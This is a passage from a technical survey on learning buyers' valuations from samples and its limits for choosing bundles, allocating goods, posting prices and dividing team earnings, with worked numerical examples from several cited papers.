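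Gauthier and colleagues use learnability to test whether a buyer belongs to a narrower class. They fit a demand function to the purchases and calculate how far it could be from the true one. If the fitted function violates a property, such as the goods being substitutes, by more than this error could explain, they conclude that the buyer violates it too. This conclusion has a small probability of being wrong, but accepting that risk makes some tests much faster. For example, preferences are weakly separable if the buyer's preferences among some goods, such as foods, don't depend on how much the buyer has of anything else. Testing for this exactly is NP-hard, but their approximate test takes polynomial time.

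Choices that contain mistakes can sometimes reveal more about an agent's preferences than perfect choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still working out how to act. It shows that if the learner knows only that the agent's average shortfall from optimal behaviour shrinks to zero, the learner can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing more. An agent that soon stops trying inferior actions doesn't reveal how much worse they are. But if the agent is "Boltzmann rational", meaning that it chooses better actions more often according to a particular exponential formula, the learner can estimate the rewards themselves. The error then depends on how often the agent visits each state.

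The same is true of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a customer prefers S to T with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(v(S) − v(T)))),

where β measures how consistent she is. If β is 1 and she chooses S 73% of the time, S is worth 1 more than T. Her inconsistency reveals the scale, but only because the learner knows β. If β were 1/2, the same answers would mean a difference of 2.

### Paying agents to answer truthfully

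All of these methods assume that agents respond honestly. A customer who values a tent at $200 has a reason to refuse it at $189 if she expects the shop to lower the price. The repeated halving described above is especially easy to exploit, since every refusal leads to a cheaper offer.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) combines comparisons with payments that remove most of the incentive to lie. Its main example is a grid operator that pays households to shift their electricity use. Each household answers K questions about which of two changes it would prefer. The operator estimates each household's costs from its answers and picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost.

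The operator then uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which pays each household the amount by which its participation lowers the others' total cost. For example, suppose one of three households must delay its heating, and the delay would cost them $3, $5 and $6 respectively. The operator picks the $3 household and pays it $5, because the $5 household would otherwise have had to delay. If the chosen household had claimed a cost of $4.50, it would still have received $5, but if it had claimed $5.50, it would not have been chosen and would have lost its $2 profit. A household's answers affect whether it is chosen but not what it is paid if chosen, so it does best by telling the truth.

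This argument is exact when the operator knows the reported costs. When the operator has only estimates, Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household can gain at most ε_K by answering strategically, and an honest household loses at most ε_K by taking part. If all N households are honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most N·ε_K, with a slightly larger ε_K. Up to logarithmic factors, ε_K shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. If the operator repeats the process over T rounds, the total loss grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average loss per round goes to zero.

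The method makes the strong assumptions that honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β and that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of d known features. The operator also has to ask each agent more than d(d + 1)/2 questions. For an additive valuation over 50 items, d would be 50, so each agent would have to make at least 1,276 comparisons. Adding a term for every pair of items would let the model represent some substitution between them, but it would raise d to 1,275 and the number of comparisons per agent to more than 813,000.

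## Is an accurately learned valuation good enough for choosing a bundle?

An accurately learned valuation is not always good enough for choosing a bundle. A learner can predict a valuation perfectly on almost every bundle it is likely to encounter and still be unable to identify the best one. This can happen even with coverage functions, which are among the easiest valuations to predict.

A PMAC learner can lead a buyer to a bad choice because it may get a small share of bundles wrong. Suppose a shop sells 50 items, every bundle is equally likely, and the predictions are within 10% of the truth on 95% of bundles. The other 5% contains about 56 trillion bundles, and their predicted values could be anything. If just one of them is hugely overestimated, it will look like the best bundle in the shop. The buyer will also miss the best bundle if its predicted value is far too low.

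### Optimisation from samples

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* asks whether a learner can choose well from samples by any method, whether or not it predicts values first. The learner sees polynomially many random bundles from a distribution D, with their true values, and then picks a bundle S of at most k items. It achieves a factor of α if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

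E[v(S)] ≥ (1/α) · max { v(T) : |T| ≤ k }.

The expectation is over the learner's own random choices, and computing time is unlimited. The limit k, which could represent shelf space or an advertising budget, prevents the learner from choosing every item.

The learner's bundle must compete with the best of all bundles of the allowed size, not just the best one in the sample, which would be easy to match. No learner can succeed for every distribution D that might generate the sample, since D might produce only the empty bundle, so the question is whether any distribution is informative enough.

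One might expect an accurately learned coverage function to be good enough for choosing a bundle, because coverage functions can be learned to within any constant factor above 1 and are easy to maximise with value queries. The greedy method, which keeps adding the item that raises the value most, always finds a bundle worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one. If the number of points to be covered is polynomial in n, adaptive value queries can recover the whole function exactly.

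But *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* proves that no distribution is informative enough to guarantee a constant share of the best value. With polynomially many samples, no algorithm can guarantee a share above 2^(−Ω(√log n)) if the number of points is polynomial, or above n^(−1/5 + ε), for any constant ε > 0, if it is unrestricted. Both limits shrink to zero as n grows.

### Ten groups of websites

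Suppose an advertiser can advertise on up to 200 of 10 million websites and wants to reach as many people as possible. Only ten groups of 200 sites have any readers. In each of the nine bad groups, the sites draw from a single pool of 4,000 readers. Each site reaches 2,000 of them, and any two sites have exactly 1,000 readers in common. In the one good group, each site reaches 1,000 readers of its own, plus 1,000 readers who visit every site in the group.

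| Sites from one group | Readers, if the group is good | Readers, if the group is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 201,000 | at most 4,000 |

The advertiser has records of 100,000 past campaigns, each with up to 200 sites and the total number of people reached. If the groups are random, the chance that at least one of these campaigns used three or more sites from the same group is about 1%. If none did, the records would look the same whichever group was good.

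Even if someone then told the advertiser what the ten groups were, it could only guess which one was good. Whatever 200 sites it picks, on average at most 20 are in the good group, and these reach about 21,000 people. The nine bad groups add at most 36,000, for a total of about 57,000, which is less than 30% of what the good group alone would reach.

Yet the advertiser could predict the reach of similar campaigns almost perfectly by counting 2,000 readers for the first site from each group and 1,000 for the second. This rule can fail only for campaigns with three or more sites from one group, which almost never occur in the data. With value queries, an advertiser who knew the groups could find the good group by asking for the reach of each whole group.

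A much larger sample would eventually include three sites from one group. The general proof therefore makes the good and bad values agree for up to about log log n items from a group, which is enough to defeat any polynomial number of samples. It builds both values from the coverage functions

C_p(y) = p·(1 − (1 − 1/p)^y),

where y is the number of items from the group, and finds suitable weights by solving a system of linear equations. In the example, the values in thousands are y + C₁(y) for the good group and 2·C₂(y) for a bad one, which agree at y = 1 and y = 2.

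The theorem is about very large n. For a million items, the proof's bound on the weights has more than 200 digits, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. The website example suggests the problem can appear in much smaller markets.

### Hiding the good group in large bundles

The values of large bundles could also reveal which group is good. A campaign on half of all the websites would use about 100 sites from each group, and its reach would depend on how many came from the good one. The proof prevents this with masking items. It divides the readers of every group into slices, and each masking item reaches one random slice of all the readers. A large bundle contains enough masking items to reach everyone, so its value is the same whichever group is good.

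The sizes have to balance. If the number of points is unrestricted, the construction has slightly fewer than n^(1/5) groups, each with slightly fewer than n^(2/5) items, and n^(3/5) slices. The limit k equals the size of a group. A bundle of up to about n^(3/5) items contains, on average, less than one item from any given group, and a much larger bundle reaches every slice. But k masking items reach at most a fraction n^(−1/5) of the readers. Picking items from the groups does little better, because on average only about one in n^(1/5) of them is good. To keep the number of points polynomial, the proof uses smaller groups of 2^(√log n) items, which gives the weaker limit.

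Unlike the earlier limits on prediction, which relied on distributions chosen to be difficult, this limit holds for every distribution, so a seller can't avoid it by designing a better random experiment. It also applies to any fixed list of polynomially many questions, since random draws from the list would soon produce all of them. The greedy method avoids the limit by basing its questions on earlier answers.

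### What a learner can optimise from samples

Some valuations are easier to optimise than to learn. For a unit-demand customer, any bundle that contains her favourite item is optimal. If the samples are random bundles of k items, at least one of about n·log n samples will very likely contain her favourite. The learner can then return the most valuable sampled bundle.

Samples of large random bundles may not determine the rest of an agent's valuation. Suppose a unit-demand agent, who values a bundle at the value of its best item, values one item at less than 1 and every other item at exactly 1. Only the bundle containing that item alone reveals its value, and large random bundles always include other items. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* calls a valuation recoverable if a learner can predict the value of every bundle to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n², where n is the number of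 items. For submodular valuations, this is accurate enough for the greedy method to get about 63% of the best value. The unit-demand example shows that recoverability isn't necessary for choosing a good bundle, since any large bundle is worth 1, the most possible.

If predictions are within a small constant percentage of the true value on every bundle, but not within the required 1/n², an algorithm that can look up only polynomially many of them may be unable to guarantee a factor much better than √n. This is because small errors can hide the direction in which the true value rises. With unlimited time, the learner could check every prediction instead.

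For submodular valuations in general, the best possible approximation factor is n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm that achieves it uses random bundles of k, √n and √n + 1 items. It compares average bundle values to estimate how much each item adds to a random bundle of √n items. Then, with equal probability, it either returns the best sampled bundle of k items, or groups items with similar estimates into about 3·log n bins and returns k random items from a random bin.

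To see where n^(1/4) comes from, suppose a random bundle of √n items is worth at least a quarter as much as the best allowed bundle, and k is at most √n. Then a random bundle of k items is worth at least k/(4√n) of the best bundle's value. Some sampled bundle also contains the most valuable single item, which is worth at least 1/k of that value. The product of k/√n and 1/k is 1/√n, so at least one of these two fractions is n^(−1/4) or more. If random bundles are worth less than a quarter of the best, valuable items stand out in the estimates, and a similar trade-off over the size of their bin gives the same factor.

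This factor is smaller than the limit of about n^(1/3) for predicting submodular valuations. The two are not directly comparable, because the limit applies to the worst distribution and this guarantee applies to a convenient one.

The matching lower bound for optimisation uses simpler good, bad and masking items. Suppose there are a million items, including one good group of 50 and 19 bad groups of 50. Each good item adds 1 to a bundle's value, while bad items add 1 each up to a total of 10. The remaining items are masking items. Each of the first 1,000 masking items in a bundle moves the bundle's value another 1/1,000 of the way from the value of its good and bad items to 60, so a bundle with at least 1,000 masking items is always worth 60.

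For any 100,000 bundles of any sizes, there is about a 0.1% chance that their values give any information about which group is good. When they give none, any 50 items the learner picks are worth at most 13 on average, while the good group is worth 50.

### Curvature

The results are much better if no item loses most of its value when the customer already holds other items. The curvature c of a submodular valuation is the largest share of stand-alone value that any item can lose in this way. An additive valuation has c = 0. If c = 0.2, an item worth $10 alone always adds at least $8.

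If items enter the sampled bundles independently, the learner can estimate an item's average contribution by subtracting the average value of the samples without it from that of the samples with it. Choosing the k items with the highest estimates guarantees about (1 − c)² of the best value. One factor of 1 − c accounts for the value that the chosen items may lose when combined, and the other accounts for the possibility that the best items looked less valuable in random bundles than they are together.

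Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, in *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, improve this share to

(1 − c)/(1 + c − c²)

and prove that it is the best possible. Their samples are uniformly random bundles of at most k items. The improvement comes from also considering a random bundle as a possible answer. If the best items add little to random bundles, those bundles must already be valuable. When a random bundle is worth a share x of the best, the items with the highest estimates are worth at least (1 − c)(1 − cx). The worst case is when the two are equal, which gives the formula.

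The table compares these guarantees with that of the greedy method, which uses value queries.

| Curvature c | First guarantee from samples | Best guarantee from samples | Greedy with value queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 69% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 66% |

Balkanski and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 items, of which 100 were good and 1,000 bad. Each good item added 1, as did each of the first ten bad items. Further bad items added 1 − c, and all other items added nothing. A learner can tell from samples which 1,100 items have value, but not which of those are good. With c = 0.5, a learner that picks k = 100 of the 1,100 would get a value of about 60, compared with 100 for the best bundle and about 1 for a random one.

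The learner has to get the curvature c from a source other than the data. Suppose one customer values a bundle at the number of items it contains from a secret list of n^(1/3) items, and another does the same but caps the value at log n. The first valuation has curvature 0 and the second has curvature 1. Random bundles of up to n^(1/3) items almost never contain more than log n items from the list, so the two customers look identical in the data. Testing predictions on withheld records would not reveal the difference either.

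### Minimising a cost

A manufacturer with economies of scale may want to minimise its production cost minus its revenue. If the cost is submodular and prices are fixed, this difference is also submodular. It can fall when items are added, so it isn't a valuation in the usual sense. If there is no limit on bundle size, an algorithm can find the exact minimum in polynomial time using value queries.

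Balkanski and Singer's *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* also shows that samples can be enough to learn a function but not to minimize it. It constructs submodular functions with values between 0 and 1 that a fast algorithm can learn to within any desired average error under any distribution. Yet no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee a value closer to the minimum than 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

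Their simplest example assumes that every bundle is equally likely. Suppose there are 10,000 items, and 100 of them form a secret set. A bundle missing at least one secret item costs 1/2 plus 1/20,000 for each item in it. A bundle that contains the whole secret set costs 1/20,000 for each item outside the set, so the secret set alone costs nothing. A random bundle contains the whole set with probability 2^(−100). The learner will therefore predict 1/2 + |S|/20,000 for a bundle S, which is right for almost every bundle, and conclude that it should choose the empty bundle, which costs 1/2.

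Flipping a coin to choose between the empty bundle and the bundle of all items does as well as any algorithm in the worst case, and it uses no data. Submodularity implies that these two bundles together cost at most as much as any bundle S plus the bundle of all items not in S. If the cost function f takes values between 0 and 1, the coin flip therefore costs at most f(S)/2 + 1/2 on average, which is within 1/2 of the minimum.

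The same problem arises when minimising convex functions. Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* that minimising a convex function from samples can require exponentially many samples in its dimension, even when the function is PAC-learnable.

### Records that show who was reached

The website example depends on records that list only how many people each campaign reached. If they also showed which people, the advertiser could see that a bad group's sites all draw on the same 4,000 readers, while a good group's sites keep reaching new ones. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies records of this kind, where each sample shows which points a bundle covers.

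The learner assumes that an item covers every point that was covered in all the samples containing it. This estimate includes every point the item covers, but may also include points that only other items covered. The learner then looks for the best bundle T according to these estimates, flips a coin, and returns either T or the first sampled bundle.

The coin flip between T and the first sampled bundle compensates for the overestimates. An item stays credited with a point it doesn't cover only if other items covered that point in every sample that included the item. With enough samples, this is likely only for points that almost every sampled bundle covers. The first sampled bundle therefore almost certainly covers all the points wrongly credited to T, so T's estimated value is at most the combined true value of T and that bundle. The coin flip then achieves at least half the estimated value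 on average.

Chen and colleagues need three assumptions about the distribution:

- Sampled bundles have at most k items.
- Every item appears with at least a polynomially small probability.
- Items are negatively correlated, so the presence of one doesn't make others more likely.

The learner then gets at least half of the best value with unlimited computing time, or about 32% in polynomial time. If the samples are uniformly random bundles of exactly k items, a variant raises these shares to almost 100% and 63%, under mild conditions on k and the number of points. If any one of the three assumptions fails, then for some distributions no learner can guarantee a constant share of the best value.

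Half the best bundle's value is also the most that any learner can guarantee under these assumptions. Suppose an advertiser uses 200 sites per campaign, and every past campaign used the same 199 regular sites plus one new one. Each new site reaches 1,000 people. One regular site reaches 199,000 people and the others reach nobody, but the advertiser can't tell from its records which one is valuable. The best campaign combines that site with 199 new ones and reaches 398,000 people. The advertiser can't identify it, so any mix of 200 sites it chooses reaches 200,000 people on average.

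The third assumption fails for items like tents and pegs that people buy together. Few sellers have records that break a customer's value down into separate points. The method is a better fit for advertisers who can track individual readers than for a shop.

### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

An optimiser looks at only a few of the 2^n bundles. To choose 10 items out of 50, the greedy method evaluates 50 + 49 + … + 41 = 455 bundles, and errors on the others don't affect its choice. Qian and colleagues therefore require accuracy only on the bundles that the optimiser visits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the learned function f must satisfy

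(1 − β)·v(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ (1 + β)·v(S)

for every bundle S that the optimiser evaluates when it runs on f.

They prove that this is enough for several optimisers. For the greedy method and a submodular valuation, let ρ = (1 − β)/(1 + β). The greedy method always adds the item with the highest prediction, so the true value of its new bundle is at least ρ times that of the best possible addition. By submodularity, the best addition closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best bundle. If X_i is the bundle after i steps and OPT is the best value, then

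v(X_{i+1}) ≥ ρ·( (1 − 1/k)·v(X_i) + OPT/k ).

After k steps, the greedy bundle is worth at least this share of OPT:

(ρ/k) / (1 − ρ(1 − 1/k)) · ( 1 − ρ^k·(1 − 1/k)^k ).

| Error β | Guaranteed share, k = 10 | Guaranteed share, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

The guarantee weakens quickly because errors can accumulate at every step. For the guaranteed share to stay constant as k grows, β has to shrink in proportion to 1/k.

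A learner can't always meet this condition from passive data. If some distribution let a learner meet it for all coverage functions, with β of order 1/k, the greedy method would find a bundle worth a constant share of the best, which the coverage theorem rules out. In the website example, the learned function is accurate until the greedy method evaluates a third site from the same group. The good group starts to differ from the bad ones at that point, but the data give no information about such bundles.

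The condition is more plausible when past buyers built up their bundles much as the optimiser would. But the optimiser's path depends on the learned function, so nobody knows in advance which bundles the data need to cover. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the link between their practical method and the theory as "motivational rather than a formal implication". The method constructs artificial paths of improving solutions from the existing data. It had the best average rank among 25 methods on five standard design problems, none of which involved learning a buyer's valuation.

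Qian and colleagues also describe a result for a learner that only has to choose well from a set of bundles drawn from the same distribution as its data. This is possible for exactly the PMAC-learnable classes of functions. A shop that wants to pick the most valuable of 20 typical packages is therefore in a much better position than one that wants to design the best possible package.

A shop could check the path condition by asking the customer to value every bundle the greedy method visited. Checking a choice of 10 items out of 50 would take 455 value queries. With the same number of queries, the shop could run the greedy method on her true valuation and wouldn't need the learned one.

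## Can goods be allocated well without learning the valuations?

A seller can often divide goods among several buyers reasonably well without learning anyone's valuation. The usual measure of success is total value, the sum of what the buyers' bundles are worth to them. If the buyers' valuations are XOS, simple item prices can achieve about half of the highest possible total. Achieving the highest total can take as much communication as describing one buyer's entire valuation, even if the buyers know their own valuations perfectly and answer honestly.

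### How much the agents must communicate

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves this limit with a two-agent example. Suppose Ana's valuation is v, and Ben values any bundle at what Ana would lose by giving it up if she owned everything. Ben then gains exactly what Ana loses, so every division of the items has the same total value.

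Let w be another valuation that Ana might have, and suppose she and Ben would have the same conversation if she had w and he mirrored w. Each agent's messages depend only on that agent's own valuation and the earlier messages, so they would also have this conversation if Ana had v and Ben mirrored w, or if Ana had w and Ben mirrored v. In every case, Ana gets the same bundle S*.

When Ana has v and Ben mirrors w, the best division gives her the bundle that maximises v(S) − w(S). When Ana has w and Ben mirrors v, it gives her the bundle that minimises v(S) − w(S). S* can both maximise and minimise this difference only if the difference is the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so it must be zero for every bundle, which makes v and w identical. Each valuation Ana could have therefore needs its own conversation.

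Suppose there are 50 items. Bundles of fewer than 25 items are worth 0 to Ana, bundles of more than 25 are worth 1, and each bundle of exactly 25 could be worth 0 or 1. There are about 126 trillion bundles of 25 items, so some conversations to find the best allocation must be at least 126 trillion bits long, or about 16 terabytes. Guaranteeing more than half of the best total value is just as hard, because the total in this example is always 0, 1 or 2. With two agents, selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder already guarantees half.

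These valuations have extreme complementarity, but the problem remains when returns diminish. Nisan and Segal construct submodular valuations that differ only slightly on the bundles of 25 items, and show that guaranteeing more than 99% of the best total for 50 items still takes about 126 trillion bits. But the seller can easily guarantee half of the best total by offering the items one at a time and giving each to the agent who reports the highest marginal value for it. Suppose Ana values either of two items at $10 and gains nothing from having the second as well, while Ben values the first at $9 and the second at nothing. Ana gets the first item, and the second is then worth nothing to either agent. The total is $10, compared with $19 if Ben had received the first item and Ana the second.

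With gross substitutes valuations, the agents can find the best allocation, to any desired precision, with polynomial communication. In Nisan and Segal's protocol, the seller proposes a price for each item and a target surplus for each agent. Any agent who could beat her target at those prices names a bundle that would do so, and the seller uses the answers to revise the proposal. Some of these agents would need more than a gigabyte to describe their valuations even roughly, as we saw earlier, but here they only have to say what they would buy at particular prices.

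### Assuming linear utility

A similar limit applies when people choose a policy together. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for allocating donor hearts. It describes a policy's outcome by d numbers, such as the average life years gained per heart and the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year. If all we know is that people never prefer lower numbers, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with d, even for two people.

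In the proof, each of two people has a secret list of acceptable outcomes, and no possible outcome is at least as good as another on every measure. The best choice is an outcome on both lists, if there is one. Checking whether the lists overlap takes about as many bits of communication as there are outcomes that could be on them. The argument works even with only two measures, because any number of outcomes can trade one measure against the other, so the lists can be as long as we like. The difficulty comes from allowing utility to jump arbitrarily between similar outcomes.

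Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assume that utility is a weighted sum of the measures. With six measures, they could estimate a person's weights from about 40 comparisons between hypothetical outcomes. Even so, while 26 people finished the survey, another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average.

The current US policy achieves 66% of the best result possible in hindsight, as measured by the participants' combined utility function, while a policy optimised for that function achieves 95%. Both figures depend on the assumption that utility is linear. Zilberstein and colleagues compared the linear model with language models that could also read the participants' written explanations, and none of the language models predicted participants' answers more accurately. But a linear function can't represent someone who cares about fairness only until it reaches an acceptable level.

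### Posted prices

A seller who can accept a lower total value can fix a price for each item in advance. Buyers then arrive one at a time, and each buys the bundle she likes best at those prices from what is left. She has no reason to misrepresent her tastes, because she cannot change the prices she faces. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, 2015) proves that if buyers have XOS valuations, drawn independently from distributions the seller knows, some prices achieve at least half of the best total value on average.

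Suppose a seller has one tent. The first buyer values it at $100, and the second values it at $1,000 with probability 10% and at nothing otherwise. The higher of the two values averages $190, and the seller sets the price at half of this, $95. The first buyer always buys, so the total value is $100, or 53% of $190. No seller who must decide whether to sell to the first buyer before meeting the second could do better, because waiting for the second buyer also yields $100 on average.

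The proof for one item adds the seller's revenue and the buyers' surplus. Let p be half the expected highest value, and let π be the probability that the item sells. Revenue averages pπ. The buyer with the highest value finds the item unsold with probability at least 1 − π, and buying it then gives her an average surplus of at least 2p − p = p. The total value therefore averages at least pπ + p(1 − π) = p, which is half the expected highest value.

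With many items, the seller prices each item at half its average contribution to the best allocation. An item's contribution is its weight in the XOS clause that determines the value of its owner's bundle. If the item sells, the revenue covers half of this contribution. If it doesn't, the buyer who would have received it in the best allocation could have bought it, for a surplus equal to the other half on average. Other buyers may already have taken part of her bundle, but her clause guarantees that the remaining items are worth at least the sum of their weights. Because the best allocation depends on the buyers' valuations, the lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* set each price to its expected value over a fresh, independent draw of valuations.

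The seller may lose up to half of the possible value this way, but doesn't have to learn any individual buyer's valuation. Each buyer works out her own best purchase, which amounts to answering one demand query. The seller must still know the distributions well enough to set the prices.

### Why half-the-time prices are easier to learn

Dütting, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Combinatorial Allocations and Auctions with Few Samples* that average contributions can be impossible to estimate from a few samples. Suppose the second buyer instead values the tent at $1 million with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and at zero otherwise. The highest value now averages about $1,100, so the price should be $550. But there is a 90% chance that 100 samples of this buyer's value are all zero, which would suggest a price of $50. At that price the first buyer always takes the tent, and the total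 value is only 9% of the $1,100 average.

A better target is the price at which the tent sells half the time. Suppose the first buyer's value varies slightly around $100. At a price near $100, she buys the tent about half the time, yielding a value of about $100. Otherwise, the tent is left for the second buyer, whose value averages $1,000. The total averages about $550, half of $1,100, though the seller may never have seen a sample in which the second buyer wanted the tent.

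The same accounting as before shows why this works in general. If the item sells with probability 1/2 at price τ, revenue is τ/2 on average. The buyer with the highest value finds the item unsold at least half the time, and her surplus is then at least her value minus τ. Expected revenue and surplus therefore add up to at least half the expected highest value. The seller only has to estimate how often the item sells, and 100 samples typically give an estimate within about five percentage points.

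Dütting and colleagues extend the idea to many items. They use a fixed-point theorem to prove that, complications with ties aside, some list of prices makes every item sell exactly half the time. With polynomially many samples, a seller can find prices that achieve a factor of 2 + ε for XOS buyers.

A sample in these results is one draw of every buyer's complete valuation, and the seller can make value and demand queries about it. In the PMAC model, a sample reveals the value of only one bundle, so these results don't contradict the lower bounds on learning. They also don't apply to a shop that has only sales records, because it would need former customers willing to answer a great many questions.

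### Fewer samples for XOS buyers

In *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, Rubinstein and Singla (2026) achieve the same factor of 2 + ε with only O(log log n) samples per buyer, where n is the number of items and ε is fixed. Going from a million items to a trillion adds 0.7 to log log n. Their method also runs in polynomial time. It assumes buyers arrive in a fixed order that the seller knows.

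The method gives each item its own learner, which draws the item's price at random from a grid and gradually changes the probabilities:

1. Take one sampled set of buyers and, for each item, draw prices for all the other items.
2. Simulate the sale at different prices for this item, and find the highest price at which it still sells. Repeated halving works because lowering an item's price never stops it from selling.
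3. Use the result to adjust the learner's probabilities, so that the item sells about half the time.
4. After the last sample, pick one of the training rounds at random and draw the real prices from the probabilities the learners had in that round.

Rubinstein and Singla show that an item doesn't have to sell exactly half the time at every price its learner might pick, as long as it avoids the pattern of selling too often at low prices and too rarely at high ones. Revenue is low in both cases, and an item that sells too often at a low price is gone when the right buyer arrives.

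This weaker goal explains the double logarithm. If neighbouring prices differ by a fixed percentage, the grid needs only about log n prices. The learner detects the harmful pattern by checking each point that could divide the grid into low and high prices, and the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of these points. More items don't require more samples either, because each sampled set of buyers trains all the learners at once.

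The number of questions is much larger than the number of samples. With 1,000 items and accuracy settings of 10%, the halving takes about 11 steps per item, ignoring constants. Each sampled buyer would therefore have to answer about 11,000 demand queries, while a real buyer makes only one purchase.

If the seller has one sample per buyer, Rubinstein and Singla's prices guarantee a share on the order of 1/log log n of the best total. Dütting and colleagues' algorithm achieves a constant share from one sample, but it sometimes withholds items that a buyer chose, so she might gain by misreporting her valuation.

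### One sample for subadditive buyers

The argument for posted prices relies on XOS clauses, which a subadditive valuation may not have. Replacing the valuation with its best XOS approximation can lose a logarithmic factor. *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* (Chawla and Dang, 2026) avoids this loss. With one sample per buyer, it guarantees 1/120 of the best total on average, in any order of arrival.

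The algorithm is easiest to describe with three samples per buyer. Two provide stand-ins for the other buyers, and the third sets a threshold for each item. When a buyer arrives, the algorithm places her in a market with stand-ins for everyone else and calculates the best allocation. Her bundle in that allocation is her tentative bundle, X. The algorithm then gives each item j in X a random score q_j. It puts the third set of sampled buyers through the same steps, and the highest score each item receives becomes its threshold. The real buyer gets the items in X that are still available and for which her score is above the threshold.

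The scores must be high enough to win valuable items without blocking too many other buyers. Write q(X) for the total of the scores in X. For any list of rival scores p, the algorithm's scores satisfy

E[ v({ j in X : q_j > p_j }) ] ≥ (1/2 − ε)·v(X) + E[q(X)] − p(X).

To see why such scores exist, suppose the buyer competes with a copy of herself who draws scores in the same way. Together they win every item in X, so by subadditivity their winnings are worth at least v(X) in total, and each buyer's winnings are worth at least v(X)/2 on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single way of drawing scores works against all rivals. This score generator came from GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model.

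Adding the inequality over all the buyers shows that they keep a constant share of the value of their tentative bundles, as long as not too many of them compete for the same items. The three-sample version guarantees 1/30 of the best total, and the one-sample version guarantees a quarter of that, or 1/120. If the best allocation is worth $1.2 million, the one-sample guarantee is $10,000. Chawla and Dang didn't try to optimise these constants.

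Calculating the scores is also slow. Astra proved that for some subadditive valuations, any method of generating scores with a similar guarantee needs exponentially many value and demand queries. A single-sample algorithm that doesn't use such scores might still be fast. According to Chawla and Dang, fast algorithms exist for sellers with polynomially many samples, and the strongest guarantees a quarter of the best total.

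The algorithm needs very little information about how valuations are distributed, but it needs access to each real buyer's whole valuation when she arrives. A seller using posted prices only has to see what each buyer purchases.

### Reusing market prices for new buyers

A seller with many copies of each item can calculate market-clearing prices for one group of buyers and charge the next group the same prices. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the two groups are the same size and come from the same distribution, the second group's demand for each item will be close to its supply. With n different items, about n/ε² copies of each are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to keep demand within a factor of 1 ± ε of supply. For 50 items and ε = 10%, that is 5,000 copies of each, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

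This comparison between the two groups holds for any form of valuation, even when goods are complements. A single valuation may be impossible to learn, but the seller only chooses n prices, and a large enough group of buyers reliably shows how much people will buy at any n prices. However, the comparison requires that market-clearing item prices exist for the first group, and they are guaranteed to exist only when valuations satisfy gross substitutes.

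Ties can also lead too many buyers to ask for the same item. Suppose there are 100 buyers and one copy each of 100 items. Each buyer needs only one item, and values both her own particular item and one popular item at $1. The lowest market-clearing prices are all zero, since everyone could take her own item. But if the buyers choose by flipping coins, about 50 will ask for the popular one. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the values contain no exact coincidences of this kind, demand for each item will exceed supply by at most one. Their proof covers unit-demand buyers and a broader class based on matroids.

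The guarantee for total value is much weaker. If no bundle is worth more than 1, the best total value for n items and N buyers must be at least of order n⁴·√N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For 50 items and ε = 10%, that requires far more buyers than there are people on Earth. A real market may do well with far fewer, but this theorem doesn't show it. The seller also can't learn from the prices what a package would be worth to a particular buyer, or what to charge if the supply changes.

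### Dividing money among a team

In a cooperative game, players take the place of items, and v(S) is the amount a group S could earn by itself. Together the players earn v(N), where N is now the set of all players, and they must divide it. A division is stable if every group receives at least as much as it could earn alone. Checking this directly would require all 2^n values. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) instead looks for divisions that are stable against most groups drawn from the same distribution as the data.

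If a learned function gives the exact value of all but a share ε of groups, any division that is stable under it is also stable under the true function against all but a share ε of groups. The division must also add up to the true total, so Balcan, Procaccia and Zick assume that v(N), the value of the group containing every agent, is known.

A stable division can be easy to find even when the game is hard to learn. Suppose each group of players either wins, earning 1, or loses, earning 0, and adding players never turns a win into a loss. Learning which groups win can take exponentially many samples. But a division is stable exactly when all the money goes to players who belong to every winning group. We can therefore find a player who is in every winning group in the sample and pay that player everything. If there is no such player, no division is stable.

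Only groups that win without the chosen player would object to the division. For any one player, if groups that win without that player make up more than a share ε of the distribution, the probability that m samples include none of them is at most (1 − ε)^m. With 50 players, 167 samples are enough to make the division stable against 95% of groups drawn from the distribution, with 99% confidence. We still couldn't predict whether most new groups would win, and a rarely sampled group might earn more by leaving.

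## How well do learned valuations perform in simulated auctions?

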